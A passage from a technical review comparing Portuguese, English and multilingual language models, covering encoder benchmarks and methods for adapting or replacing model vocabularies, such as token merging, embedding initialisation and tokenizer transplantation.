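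RoBERTa's 11.5 million Portuguese tokens are only 0.04 per cent of its training text. But Wu and colleagues used 15 million tokens for continued pretraining in *Oolong*, so RoBERTa was trained on nearly as much Portuguese as researchers use to deliberately adapt a model to a language with little text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer conclude that such a model isn't performing zero-shot transfer when it handles another language.

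They criticise de Souza and colleagues for assuming that small amounts of foreign text don't matter. The objection seems weak for the main result, because the English model in that experiment was the original BERT, which was trained on 44,000 Portuguese tokens among 2.8 billion English ones, hardly enough to explain a gain of 18 points on FaQuAD. The objection is stronger for the reverse result. De Souza and colleagues found that 0.01 per cent of the sentences in their Portuguese corpus were Vietnamese, but they don't give a figure for English, which is much more common than Vietnamese on Portuguese web pages. Their Portuguese model may have learned some English before it saw an English task.

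RoBERTa tended to label parts of speech better in languages with more text in its training data (a rank correlation of 0.59 with frozen layers and 0.51 after fine-tuning). For BERT the correlations were 0.34 and 0.37. Grammatical similarity to English predicted RoBERTa's scores less well. These correlations don't prove that the non-English text caused the good results, since the languages that turn up in English corpora are often European ones in the Latin alphabet. The direct test would be to retrain the models on purely English text, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer think that is almost impossible at this scale because automatic filters let some foreign text through.

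With frozen layers, the English T5 scored 95.1 on Portuguese, a point above multilingual BERT, although its tokeniser turned 2 per cent of the Portuguese tokens into the unknown token. Fine-tuning narrows the differences between models considerably. English BERT trails multilingual BERT by 8.5 points with frozen layers and by 2.1 after fine-tuning.

### BERTimbau against the multilingual encoders

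Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2020) compare BERTimbau with multilingual BERT in *portuguese bert*, the page from which they distribute the model. On ASSIN 2 inference, multilingual BERT scored 86.8, the smaller BERTimbau 89.2 and the larger one 90.0. On named entity recognition, the larger BERTimbau scored only 0.6 points above the smaller. BERTimbau is only partly a test of Portuguese pretraining, because both versions began from weights trained on other languages. The larger one began from English BERT because there was no multilingual BERT of that size, according to *Advancing Neural Encoding of Portuguese with Transformer Albertina PT-* (2023).

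Multilingual BERT trails BERTimbau most without fine-tuning. *BERT for Sentiment Analysis* (2022) reports that BERTimbau's fixed embeddings were much better than multilingual BERT's at separating favourable from unfavourable Brazilian user reviews. Fine-tuning improved multilingual BERT a great deal, but it still did worse than BERTimbau.

Semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom, is a harder test. In *Só precisa ganhar experiência* ("Just needs to gain experience"), the model has to mark *experiência* as the thing gained. In *Improving Portuguese Semantic Role Labeling with Transformers and Transfer Learning*, Oliveira, Loureiro and Jorge (2021) had 316,155 labelled English examples and 13,665 Portuguese ones, each a verb in its sentence. Most of the Portuguese examples came from newspapers. They trained the multilingual models on the Portuguese examples, the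 English examples, or the English and then the Portuguese. The scores are F1 on Portuguese newspaper text.

| Model | Portuguese labels | English, then Portuguese labels | English labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 72.8 | 74.9 | 63.1 |
| XLM-R base | 75.2 | 76.5 | 66.6 |
| XLM-R large | 77.6 | 78.2 | 67.6 |
| BERTimbau base | 76.3 | – | – |
| BERTimbau large | 77.4 | – | – |

Without Portuguese labels, the multilingual models lost between 8.6 and 10.0 points, even though they had 23 times as many training examples. Precision fell more than recall. XLM-R large found 71 per cent of the phrases, down from 78, and 65 per cent of the phrases it marked were right, down from 77.

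Some of the loss may come from the annotation rather than the language. The Portuguese data uses 26 kinds of role and the English data 21, so a model trained only on the English labels can't produce at least five of the Portuguese ones. The Portuguese annotation also contains mistakes. In a sentence about the United States withdrawing its troops from Somalia, the annotators marked "its troops from Somalia" as the thing withdrawn, but "from Somalia" should have had its own role.

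Labelled English data helps when labelled Portuguese data is also available. Multilingual BERT, the weaker model, gained 2.1 points from training on the task in English first, while XLM-R large gained only 0.6.

Oliveira, Loureiro and Jorge also tested the models on 709 examples from product reviews full of misspellings and missing accents. BERTimbau large scored 74.9 on these and XLM-R large 73.8, whereas multilingual BERT fell to 66.9. BERTimbau large and XLM-R large are within about a point of each other on both kinds of text, and there are too few reviews to tell which is better.

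### Separating the vocabulary from the training text

BERTimbau has a Portuguese vocabulary and was also trained on far more Portuguese text than multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, so comparing the two models doesn't separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of training data. In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in other languages and ran the experiment needed to separate the two effects, but they didn't include Portuguese.

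They first compared released single-language models for nine languages with multilingual BERT on five tasks. The single-language models were better on average, but by less than two points on every task. The gaps were widest in Finnish, Turkish, Korean and Arabic, where the multilingual vocabulary splits words much more than the single-language vocabulary does and where the single-language model was also trained on at least twice as much text.

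Rust and colleagues then pretrained two versions of BERT from scratch on each language's Wikipedia, one with the language's own tokeniser and one with multilingual BERT's. The text and training were the same, so a difference between the two comes from the tokeniser. A difference between the version with the language's own tokeniser and the released model comes mostly from the amount of text. The table averages both differences over those four languages. It leaves out Indonesian, for which they also trained models, because the released Indonesian model lowercases its text and the new ones don't.

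| Task | Gain from the language's own tokeniser | Gain from the released model's extra text |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names (F1) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sentiment (accuracy, no Finnish data) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Question answering (F1) | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Sentence structure (labelled attachment) | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 0.0 | 0.6 |

A suitable tokeniser improved results about as much as the extra text in question answering and sentiment, but much less in analysing sentence structure. These averages cover very different amounts of extra text. The released Turkish model was trained on more than 40 times as much Turkish as multilingual BERT, and the extra text added 4.4 points in question answering, against 1.2 from the tokeniser. The Korean model was trained on only about twice as much Korean, and the tokeniser added 1.6 points, against 0.8 from the text. The released models were also trained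 slightly differently, so the last column does not purely measure the effect of text.

As a further check, they froze multilingual BERT's layers and retrained only its embeddings, once with each tokeniser. The language's own tokeniser usually gave better results here too. Across both kinds of model and all five languages, it did better in 38 of 48 comparisons.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that multilingual BERT uses 1.45 tokens per Portuguese word, compared with 1.37 for English, 2.13 for Turkish and 2.45 for Finnish. Rust and colleagues found that the performance gap between monolingual and multilingual models was usually negligible in languages where the vocabulary and the amount of text were similar. So BERTimbau's lead over multilingual BERT probably comes mostly from its 2.68 billion tokens of Portuguese web text, with little of it due to its Portuguese tokeniser.

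English BERT splits Portuguese into 1.86 tokens per word, nearly as many as multilingual BERT produces for Arabic (1.95). In Arabic, using the multilingual tokeniser lowered question-answering scores by 2.2 points. If the effect were similar in Portuguese, splitting would account for only a small part of the 14-point gap between the English and Portuguese models on FaQuAD. This is a loose comparison across languages and tests. The Arabic models also learned the multilingual vocabulary's pieces from Arabic text, whereas English BERT was trained on almost no Portuguese.

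### Two new Portuguese encoders and two different winners

BERTimbau uses a 2018 design, and several groups have since trained replacements on much more text. *NorBERTo* (2026) describes one trained on a corpus of 331 billion tokens. Two other 2026 reports compare their models with XLM-R large and disagree completely about it.

In *PortBERT*, Scheible-Schmitt, He and Mendes (2026) trained a RoBERTa-style model from scratch on 457 gigabytes of Portuguese, with a Portuguese vocabulary of 52,000 tokens. They tested it on four tasks translated from English. The table shows results for the large models, including EuroBERT, a recent multilingual encoder for 15 languages.

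| Large model | Sentence similarity | Inference (RTE) | Pronouns (WNLI) | Paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 90.1 | 82.3 | 57.8 | 90.4 | 84.0 |
| EuroBERT 610m | 88.5 | 78.3 | 59.2 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| PortBERT | 88.6 | 72.6 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 82.3 |
| BERTimbau | 89.5 | 75.5 | 59.2 | 88.2 | 82.2 |

(The average counts some tasks twice, because it includes two measures each for similarity and paraphrases.)

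The multilingual models score higher on average, but nearly all of XLM-R's lead over PortBERT comes from the inference task, where XLM-R got 228 of 277 questions right and PortBERT got 201. On the pronoun task, PortBERT's four-point lead amounts to three questions out of 71. Each score is the best of 28 fine-tuning runs with different settings, chosen using the same questions that produce the score, so every model's score is higher than it would be on new text.

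Scheible-Schmitt and colleagues suggest that XLM-R's advantage comes partly from its greater size, 560 million parameters against PortBERT's 357 million. But the whole difference is in the embedding table, which has 1,024 values per token and covers 250,002 tokens in XLM-R and 52,009 in PortBERT. Without these tables, each model has 303,888,384 parameters. Most of XLM-R's extra parameters belong to tokens that hardly ever occur in Portuguese. Its advantage more likely comes from what its layers learned from 2.5 terabytes of text in more than 100 languages.

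Osório, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *PORTULAN ExtraGLUE Datasets and Models*, produced the test questions by machine translation and checked 50 examples from each task. In the inference task, 2 per cent of the examples had translation errors, but none of the answers had become wrong. In the pronoun task, translation had made 4 to 6 per cent of the answers wrong. In one example, Jane gives candy to Joan because "she" wasn't hungry, but the European Portuguese version calls both women *Joana*, so the question can't be answered.

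They also left out CoLA, the grammar test on which scores fell most when *Oolong* changed the word order. The translator corrects the mistakes the model is supposed to spot, so "They drank the pub" becomes *Eles beberam no bar* ("They drank in the bar"). The Portuguese average is therefore a poor measure of grammatical ability, where a model trained on more Portuguese might have its clearest advantage.

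*BERTomelo* (Oliveira, Van Erven and Garcia, 2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its model was also trained from scratch, and processed 386 billion tokens in training. It uses the recent ModernBERT design and a Portuguese vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. The researchers tested it on ASSIN 2 and on finding names in Brazilian legal documents.

| Model | Pretraining language | ASSIN 2 inference (accuracy) | Names in legal text (F1) |
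|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | English | 81.2 | 75.8 |
| Multilingual BERT | many | 84.5 | 88.5 |
| BERTimbau base | Portuguese, from multilingual weights | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| BERTomelo base | Portuguese | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| XLM-R large | many | 73.3 | 87.4 |
| BERTimbau large | Portuguese, from English weights | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| BERTomelo large | Portuguese | 89.3 | 91.1 |

In this table, XLM-R large scores 73.3 on ASSIN 2, 11 points below the much smaller multilingual BERT and only three above de Souza and colleagues' model with no pretraining. The low score looks like a result of failed fine-tuning. Oliveira, Van Erven and Garcia fine-tuned the large models with a single group of settings, while Scheible-Schmitt and colleagues tried 28 combinations for each model and task. A model that learns badly with one learning rate may do very well with another. The comparison with BERTimbau is also uneven,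 because its ASSIN 2 scores come from the original BERTimbau study. Multilingual BERT scored 86.8 in that study and 84.5 in this table, so BERTimbau leads it by 4.7 points in the table but by only 2.4 when both scores come from the original study.

ModernBERT, a newer English model, has nearly the same design and size as the smaller BERTomelo, but scores 6.5 points lower on Portuguese inference and 15.6 lower on recognising names. The larger gap on names agrees with Deshpande and colleagues, who found that altered text harms the labelling of individual words much more than judgements about whole sentences. Six years of progress in English encoders did little for Portuguese inference. De Souza and colleagues got 82.6 on ASSIN 2 with the English BERT of 2018, slightly more than ModernBERT's 81.2, though the two groups fine-tuned their models differently.

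### When each kind of model wins

BERTimbau and XLM-R appear in two of these studies in both sizes, which makes it possible to see what size does.

| Test | BERTimbau base | XLM-R base | BERTimbau large | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles, newspapers | 76.3 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Semantic roles, product reviews | 73.3 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 73.8 |
| Average of the translated tasks | 80.3 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 84.0 |

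Among the smaller models, BERTimbau leads on all three tests, though never by much. Among the larger ones, XLM-R matches or beats it except on the misspelled reviews. A likely reason is that a small multilingual model must divide its weights among a hundred languages, while a larger one has room for them. Rust and colleagues cite earlier work showing that larger models suffer less from this "curse of multilinguality".

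The number of labelled examples matters more than this. With none in Portuguese, the obvious choice is a multilingual model that has learned the task in English, though in semantic role labelling it scored about nine points lower than with Portuguese labels. With a few hundred, as in FaQuAD, a model pretrained in Portuguese scored 14 points higher than one pretrained in English. De Souza and colleagues didn't test a multilingual model there, so we don't know how much of that gap one would have closed. With several thousand, careful fine-tuning often makes more difference than the choice between a good multilingual encoder and a good Portuguese one.

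The size of the gap also depends on the task. Even English BERT comes within about two points of multilingual BERT at labelling parts of speech after fine-tuning, so the choice hardly matters there. An English encoder is a poor choice for finding names or exact answers in Portuguese, and I have found no fine-tuned comparison in which one beat a comparable multilingual model.

The Portuguese encoders were faster. PortBERT large processed 71 examples a second, compared with 47 for the multilingual XLM-R large, although the two didn't always run under the same conditions.

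### Generative models

None of these comparisons includes a generative model, although people now often use one to classify Portuguese text or extract names from it. *Large Languages Models in Brazilian Portuguese* (Cruz-Castañeda and Amadeus, 2025) dates the era of such models to OpenAI's GPT-3 and defines them by the scaling up of model size, training text and computing power. Scale changes the comparison between English, Portuguese and multilingual models in at least two ways.

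A large instruction-tuned model can attempt a task from a description, without labelled examples in any language. GPT-5.4 did well in the Portuguese dialogue games without fine-tuning for them. The small size of FaQuAD (837 examples) was the main constraint on the English BERT, but it matters much less to someone using a model like GPT-5.4.

The label "English" is also less accurate for models trained on this much text. If the trillion-token corpus behind OpenLLaMA contained Portuguese in the same proportion as RoBERTa's, it would hold about 400 million Portuguese tokens, roughly 9,000 times as many as BERT's training data. Many generative models for Portuguese, including the Portuguese T5 models and the adapted versions of Tucano 2, start from a mainly English model of this kind or from a multilingual one, so their scores reflect a mixture of pretraining languages.

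Encoders are still cheaper to run than generative models. Scheible-Schmitt and colleagues argue that encoders also respond faster and suit sentence classification better. The speed claim is plausible, since the smaller PortBERT has 126 million parameters and generative models usually have billions. They didn't measure whether encoders are more accurate, and the leading generative models have improved so much that I would not assume it. A fine-tuned encoder is still a sensible choice for someone who has to sort millions of Portuguese documents on modest hardware, even if a large generative model would make fewer mistakes.

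## Changing the vocabulary while keeping the model

Groups that want a large generative model for Portuguese usually start from an existing model. They can keep its vocabulary, add the letters it lacks, add thousands of Portuguese tokens, or replace the vocabulary entirely. A bigger change can reduce the number of tokens needed for Portuguese text, but the model then has more embeddings to learn.

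### Keeping the old vocabulary

The Sabiá models of 2023 started from GPT-J and Meta's first LLaMA, both trained mainly on English, and continued pretraining on Portuguese text. Larcher and colleagues describe their own method as Sabiá's recipe plus a change of tokeniser, so Sabiá evidently kept the original vocabularies. They also list Sabiá's published scores on eight Portuguese tasks, measured with a few solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Continued pretraining raised the average score from 52.8 to 63.2 for GPT-J and from 62.0 to 69.2 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary, one of the worst for Portuguese, so splitting words into many tokens did not stop it from learning from Portuguese text.

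Curió is a later and larger example. Its makers took Llama 2 7B and trained it on about 150 billion tokens of Portuguese. Curió's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, the same number as Llama 2's, so they almost certainly kept it. *Tucano 2 Cool* compares the two models on ten Portuguese tests, using a score that allows for guessing:

score = average over the tests of 100 × (result − guessing) ÷ (maximum − guessing)

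A model that guesses scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Llama 2 7B scores 29.4 and Curió 42.8. Curió-Edu, a second version further trained on only about 20 billion tokens of educational and scientific text, scores 45.7. On ENEM, the Brazilian university entrance exam, Llama 2 answers 31.8 per cent of the questions correctly, Curió 50.6 and Curió-Edu 58.6. Continued pretraining can therefore improve a model substantially without changing its vocabulary, and the choice of text can matter more than the amount. *Tucano 2 Cool* cites other Portuguese adaptations that brought only small gains, or losses on some tasks.

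The drawback is that the model still splits Portuguese as finely as before. Curió uses 2.17 tokens per word in every document it reads or writes.

### Adding the missing letters

The vocabulary of Google's T5 lacked letters such as *ã*. In 2020, *Lite Training Strategies for Portuguese-English and English-Portuguese Translation* added fourteen accented characters and the word *não*, so the model had to learn only those embeddings from scratch.

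The tokeniser treated each added letter as a complete word, so it split *pão* ("bread") into three pieces, *p*, *ã* and *o*. After translation, a small program joined each added letter to its neighbours.

This repair raised the BLEU score for translating English into Portuguese from 31.15 to 35.95. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. After training on about five million sentence pairs, the repaired English T5 reached 44.56 on general web text. A T5 with a Portuguese vocabulary and Portuguese pretraining reached 45.44, and Google Translate reached 45.17.

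The two T5 models were much further apart on medical abstracts, with 39.31 for the repaired model and 45.62 for the Portuguese one. Some of this gap may come from the training settings, which limited each translation to 160 tokens, because a model with an English vocabulary reaches that limit sooner. When the researchers raised the limits for the Portuguese model, its score rose to 49.06, so the limits were hurting even the model that used fewer tokens. They did not try higher limits with the repaired English model.

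The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of English pretraining either, because the Portuguese T5 started from the English model's weights. Models that can fall back on bytes do not need this vocabulary change.

### Merging in a Portuguese vocabulary

Larcher and colleagues added far more tokens for their model, openCabrita 3B. They learned a 40,000-token vocabulary from the Portuguese Wikipedia, then extended OpenLLaMA's vocabulary from 32,000 to 52,000 tokens by appending Portuguese tokens it lacked. The old tokens kept their numbers and embeddings, and the new ones got rows at the end of the embedding table.

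On the text about constitutional law, the merged vocabulary needed over 35 per cent fewer tokens than the original for Portuguese and slightly fewer for English.

Larcher and colleagues also trained a second copy of OpenLLaMA on Portuguese with its original vocabulary, a control that most such projects omit.

| Task | OpenLLaMA | Portuguese training, old vocabulary | Portuguese training, merged vocabulary |
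|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (FaQuAD) | 58.7 | 66.7 | 62.2 |
| Sentence inference (ASSIN 2) | 43.4 | 38.8 | 67.4 |
| Sentence similarity (ASSIN 2) | 18.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 44.5 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 80.6 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
| Topics of news stories | 60.4 | 67.8 | 65.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 61.9 | 64.1 | 63.1 |

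The merged vocabulary scores higher than the old one on three tasks and lower on five. Its average is 62.4, against 58.2 for the old vocabulary, but nearly all of that lead comes from sentence inference. Without that task, the averages are 61.6 and 61.0.

The old-vocabulary model's low inference score probably has little to do with splitting. The task has two answers, and a model that always gave the same one would score about 33 on this measure. A score of 38.8 suggests that the model gave one answer to nearly every question, which can happen when a model is prompted without fine-tuning. Sabiá's version of GPT-J scored 35.5 on the same task, down from 54.9 before its Portuguese training.

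The control shows that the merged vocabulary did about as well as the old one with a third fewer tokens. It gives little sign that the shorter token sequences made the model better at Portuguese.

Larcher and colleagues also tested both copies in English, and the two scored almost the same. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible ending for an everyday scene, the old-vocabulary copy scored 54 and the merged one 53. The original OpenLLaMA's published score, from a different testing program, is 67. So the drop in English performance seems to come from the Portuguese training, not the 20,000 extra tokens.

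### Starting values for new tokens

Each new token needs a starting embedding and a second set of values that the model uses to score it as a possible next token, although some models use one set for both purposes. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of filling in these values for a token *w*, where e stands for an embedding.

The simplest is to draw them at random from a normal distribution with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the existing embeddings:

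e(w) ~ N(μ, σ²)

The second is to average the embeddings of the pieces t₁ to tₙ into which the old tokeniser cuts the word:

e(w) = (e(t₁) + … + e(tₙ)) ÷ n

Averaging the embeddings of the old pieces makes sense for a word such as *autos* if the pieces are *auto* and *s*, but less sense for *despacho* if they are *despa* and *cho*, because neither of those pieces has a meaning that could contribute to the average.

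FOCUS, a method from 2023, uses a weighted mixture of existing tokens:

e(w) = Σ αᵢ e(tᵢ), with Σ αᵢ = 1

Most of the weights α are zero. The others depend on how similar the tokens are in fastText, a separate and much simpler set of word vectors learned from plain text. *Queijo* might start as a mixture of tokens that occur in similar contexts.

The fourth method uses detokenisation. If the model already has a good internal representation of *queijo* at some layer, that representation can be turned back into an embedding:

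e(w) = Tₗ hₗ(w)

Here hₗ(w) is the hidden state of the word's last piece at layer l, the first layer from which the model can write the word out in full. Tₗ is a rotation that converts hidden states at that layer into embeddings. The researchers fit it on tokens already in the vocabulary, for which they know both the hidden state and the embedding.

Kaplan and colleagues introduced this method for whole words under the name Tokens2Words. It also limits the new tokens to words that the model can rebuild.

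#### FragMend and the word *Layla*

Mehta and colleagues extend the method to parts of words and call the result FragMend. Their example is the name *Layla*, which the original tokeniser splits into *L*, *ay* and *la*. At the first layer, the position of *ay* represents *Lay*. At the fifth, the position of *la* represents the whole name. The model builds the word up from the left, and each intermediate stage can become a new token. Adding *Lay* could then reduce the number of tokens in other words that begin with it, including words that never occurred in the sample. With only 1,000 training sequences, FragMend found two to three times as many tokens to add as Tokens2Words.

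The same part can occur in many words, as *the* does in *they* and *either*, and each word gives a different starting embedding for that part. Mehta and colleagues use the one from the earliest layer at which the model could write out the part. If the part is also a word by itself, they prefer the values from that word.

New tokens can also make splitting worse, because the tokeniser looks for added tokens before it applies any of the old merges. If *development* normally becomes *deve*, *lop*, *ment*, adding *elop* may change the split to *de*, *v*, *elop*, *ment*, which is one token more. To avoid this, Mehta and colleagues leave out parts shorter than three characters. This rule raised reading comprehension scores by up to about 15 points in their comparisons.

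#### Which method suits which script

Mehta and colleagues ran most of their tests on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, adding tokens for one language at a time. Averaging the values of the old pieces gave the best starting values for the new tokens in languages with the Latin alphabet, but the detokenisation method did best in most languages with other scripts, by around 20 points in several of them. FOCUS did poorly throughout. The detokenisation method was also weak in languages that the model does not officially support, presumably because the model's internal values for their words are poor.

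The table shows scores on Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on which guessing gives 25 per cent.

| Language | Tokens needed, relative to English | Original model | Tokens2Words | FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese (Latin script) | 1.43 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| Hungarian (Latin script) | 2.13 | 93.9 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Hindi | 4.46 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| Gujarati | 6.80 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
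| Burmese | 9.02 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |
| Odia | 9.79 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

The study did not include Portuguese. Portuguese has plenty of text and a Latin script, and its words split into far fewer pieces than Hindi words do, so its results would probably be closest to those for Vietnamese, with slightly fewer tokens and slightly lower accuracy.

### Expansion with little text

FragMend scored below the unmodified model on Belebele in all eleven languages that Mehta and colleagues tested, with a 19-point drop in Odia. On a second test, which involved sorting sentences by topic, it beat the unmodified model only in Hungarian, by 0.3 points, and Gujarati, by 1.1. The usual practice of choosing new tokens by frequency was riskier. When the researchers continued the BPE merges on the new text, scores in some languages fell by as much as 60 points.

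These models had very little text to learn from. Even in the larger of the two settings, the Hungarian model trained on about eight million tokens. Mehta and colleagues also trained only the embeddings of the new tokens, so the model's layers could not adjust to the new tokens. The results fit what Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut found for Tamil.

Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2024) are more optimistic in *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*. They looked for starting values and training methods that work with 30,000 sentences, about 0.01 gigabytes of text, and found combinations that made models faster while keeping their scores competitive. Mehta and colleagues used one training procedure for every language, so a better procedure might have avoided some of their losses. They also cite a finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that replacing a vocabulary does worse than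 expanding it when text is scarce.

Models with expanded vocabularies also save fewer tokens than they could, because they often keep writing words in the old pieces. When Mehta and colleagues had the FragMend model translate into Hindi, its output used 12.4 per cent fewer tokens than the old vocabulary would have needed for the same text, whereas the new tokeniser would have used 37.6 per cent fewer. Input text does not have this problem, because the tokeniser always uses the new entries.

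Portuguese text is not scarce. OpenCabrita was trained on 7 billion tokens, nearly a thousand times as many as the Hungarian model, and did not lose accuracy overall. The evidence of harm therefore applies more to someone with a few thousand specialised Portuguese documents than to someone with a web corpus.

### Replacing the whole vocabulary in T5

In 2020, Carmo and colleagues replaced T5's entire vocabulary with a Portuguese one. They kept it at 32,000 entries so that they could load the T5 weights without changing the network. Each Portuguese token therefore started with the embedding of an unrelated English, German, French or Romanian token. They then trained the models with four passes over BrWaC, a web corpus of 2.7 billion words, and trained a matching set with the old vocabulary.

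| Test and model size | Original T5 | Portuguese training, old vocabulary | Portuguese training, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, small | 83.9 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
| Sentence inference, base | 82.3 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| Sentence inference, large | 83.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| Finding names, base | 71.5 | 78.5 | 82.0 |

The models score higher with the new vocabulary in every comparison, but the margin varies widely. On inference, the large model gets about 12 more of the 2,448 sentence pairs right, which could easily be chance. The base model gets about 100 more right.

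Some of the gain probably comes from restoring accented letters, which Carmo and colleagues had to replace with plain ones when they tested the old-vocabulary models on names. Still, the result is some of the clearest evidence that a Portuguese vocabulary can work even when its embeddings are initialised very crudely. Training on a few billion words was enough to give all 32,000 tokens usable embeddings.

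The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was higher with the Portuguese vocabulary at every model size. Carmo and colleagues suggest this is because the models had to adapt to new tokens. Another likely reason is that each Portuguese token covers more text and so is harder to predict. This makes loss per token a poor way to compare vocabularies.

They also tried training only the embeddings while freezing the layers, similar to what Artetxe and colleagues did. The base model scored 85.1 on inference, 3.5 points below the fully trained model with the new vocabulary but slightly above the fully trained model with the old one. On rating how similar two sentences are, the embeddings-only model did worse than the original T5, with a correlation of 0.762 against 0.780. Each training pass took only about 20 per cent less time than full training.

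A 2024 follow-up, *ptt5-v2*, used the same Portuguese vocabulary and 116 billion tokens of web text, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. On three fine-tuned tasks, scored with the formula that allows for guessing, the new models beat the original T5 by 8.2 points at the smallest size and 3.9 at the largest. Larger models may have gained less because they had already learned more Portuguese from stray text, or because they had less room to improve. *ptt5-v2* did not include models with the old vocabulary, so it cannot add to the comparison in the table.

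### Borrowing embeddings from a donor model

Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, try to avoid starting with crude embeddings for the new tokens. Their method needs a donor, another model already trained with the new vocabulary. Tokens in both vocabularies keep their embeddings from the base model, the one being changed. For every other token in the new vocabulary, the method expresses the donor's embedding as a combination of the shared tokens' embeddings, then applies the same combination to those tokens' embeddings in the base model.

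Suppose that the shared tokens include *leite* ("milk") and *vinho* ("wine"), that *queijo* is new, and that each embedding has only two values. In the donor, *leite* is (1, 0), *vinho* is (0, 1) and *queijo* is (0.8, 0.3). The method proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the shared token that best matches *queijo*, which is *leite*, and gives it the weight 0.8. This leaves (0, 0.3) unexplained.
2. It finds the best match for the remainder, which is *vinho*, and works out the weights again for both tokens. They are 0.8 and 0.3, and nothing remains.
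3. It looks up the same two tokens in the base model, where *leite* might be (0, 1) and *vinho* (−1, 0). The new embedding for *queijo* is 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.3 × (−1, 0) = (−0.3, 0.8).

With real embeddings something always remains, so the search stops after k shared tokens, and Goddard and Fernandes Neto recommend k = 64. In symbols, v is the donor's embedding of the new token and Φ contains the donor's embeddings of the shared tokens. The method looks for weights x that make the error small while using at most k tokens:

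minimise ‖v − Φx‖, with at most k non-zero weights in x

The procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, is standard in signal processing. Its weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, unlike those of FOCUS. The transfer works if one set of embeddings is roughly a rotation of the other, and in the example the rotation is exact. Goddard and Fernandes Neto do not prove that this condition holds, but they cite evidence that separately trained models often come close to meeting it.

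#### Tests without further training

One experiment replaced the vocabulary of Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, with that of Llama 3. The two vocabularies share about 71,000 tokens, just over half. On MMLU, a large set of English exam questions, the original model scored 64.5. With the new vocabulary, it scored 62.2 using matching pursuit, 59.4 when every new token got the average of all existing embeddings, and 23.0 using FOCUS. FOCUS was designed to be followed by further training, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

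The score on a set of school mathematics problems fell far more, from 55.9 to 14.6. Mistral NeMo splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama 3 has tokens for groups of up to three digits. The new model therefore had to process *123* as a single token, with an embedding built from tokens that may not have been numbers. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto then tried a transplant between two models that both split numbers into single digits, the mathematics score fell by only 5.6 per cent of its original value.

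In their other main test, they moved the vocabulary of Qwen2.5 into a small Llama 3 model. The model scored 36.4 on MMLU with the new tokens' embeddings set by matching pursuit, and the same with those embeddings set to zero. The two vocabularies share about 110,000 tokens, including almost all those that occur in English tests, so the new embeddings hardly mattered. English benchmarks are therefore a weak guide to performance in Portuguese, where many of the useful tokens are new.

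### Tucano 2: a Portuguese vocabulary in Qwen3

*Tucano 2 Cool* describes this kind of transplant for Portuguese. The team started from three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and replaced the vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens with its own of 49,152. This made the embedding tables 68 per cent smaller and reduced the models to about 0.5, 1.5 and 3.7 billion parameters. The paper does not name the donor, but the most likely candidate is the project's own 0.6-billion-parameter model, which the team had trained from scratch with the same vocabulary.

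They then continued pretraining on Portuguese text alone, some from the web and some generated by other models. The smallest and largest models were each trained on 50 billion tokens, and the middle one on 100 billion. Both amounts are less than 0.3 per cent of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

Of the ten tests, models learn the five easier ones early in training, and most of these depend on predicting plausible Portuguese, such as the last word of a passage. The five harder ones are ENEM, other Brazilian university entrance exams, the Brazilian bar exam, Belebele and a Portuguese version of MMLU. *Tucano 2 Cool* reports the results just after the swap separately for each test, and the middle column of this table is calculated from them with the scoring formula.

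| Final size and tests | Qwen3 before the swap | Just after the swap | After Portuguese training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, easier | 26.4 | 14.2 | 39.9 |
| 0.5 billion, harder | 32.4 | 26.3 | 30.8 |
| 1.5 billion, easier | 40.9 | 23.2 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 billion, harder | 48.0 | 39.9 | 47.8 |
| 3.7 billion, easier | 52.5 | 26.3 | 57.4 |
| 3.7 billion, harder | 63.2 | 41.9 | 61.0 |

The swap alone lowered the models' scores by about half on the easier tests and by between a sixth and a third on the harder ones. The format of the tests may explain part of the difference. In Belebele and MMLU, the model reads a Portuguese question and picks a letter from A to D, and both vocabularies surely contain those letters. In several of the easier tests, the model judges whole Portuguese continuations, so it has to predict new tokens as well as read them. The largest model's score for predicting the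 last word of a passage fell from 60.4 to 33.1, while its Belebele score fell only from 87.9 to 81.7.

#### What the model still knew

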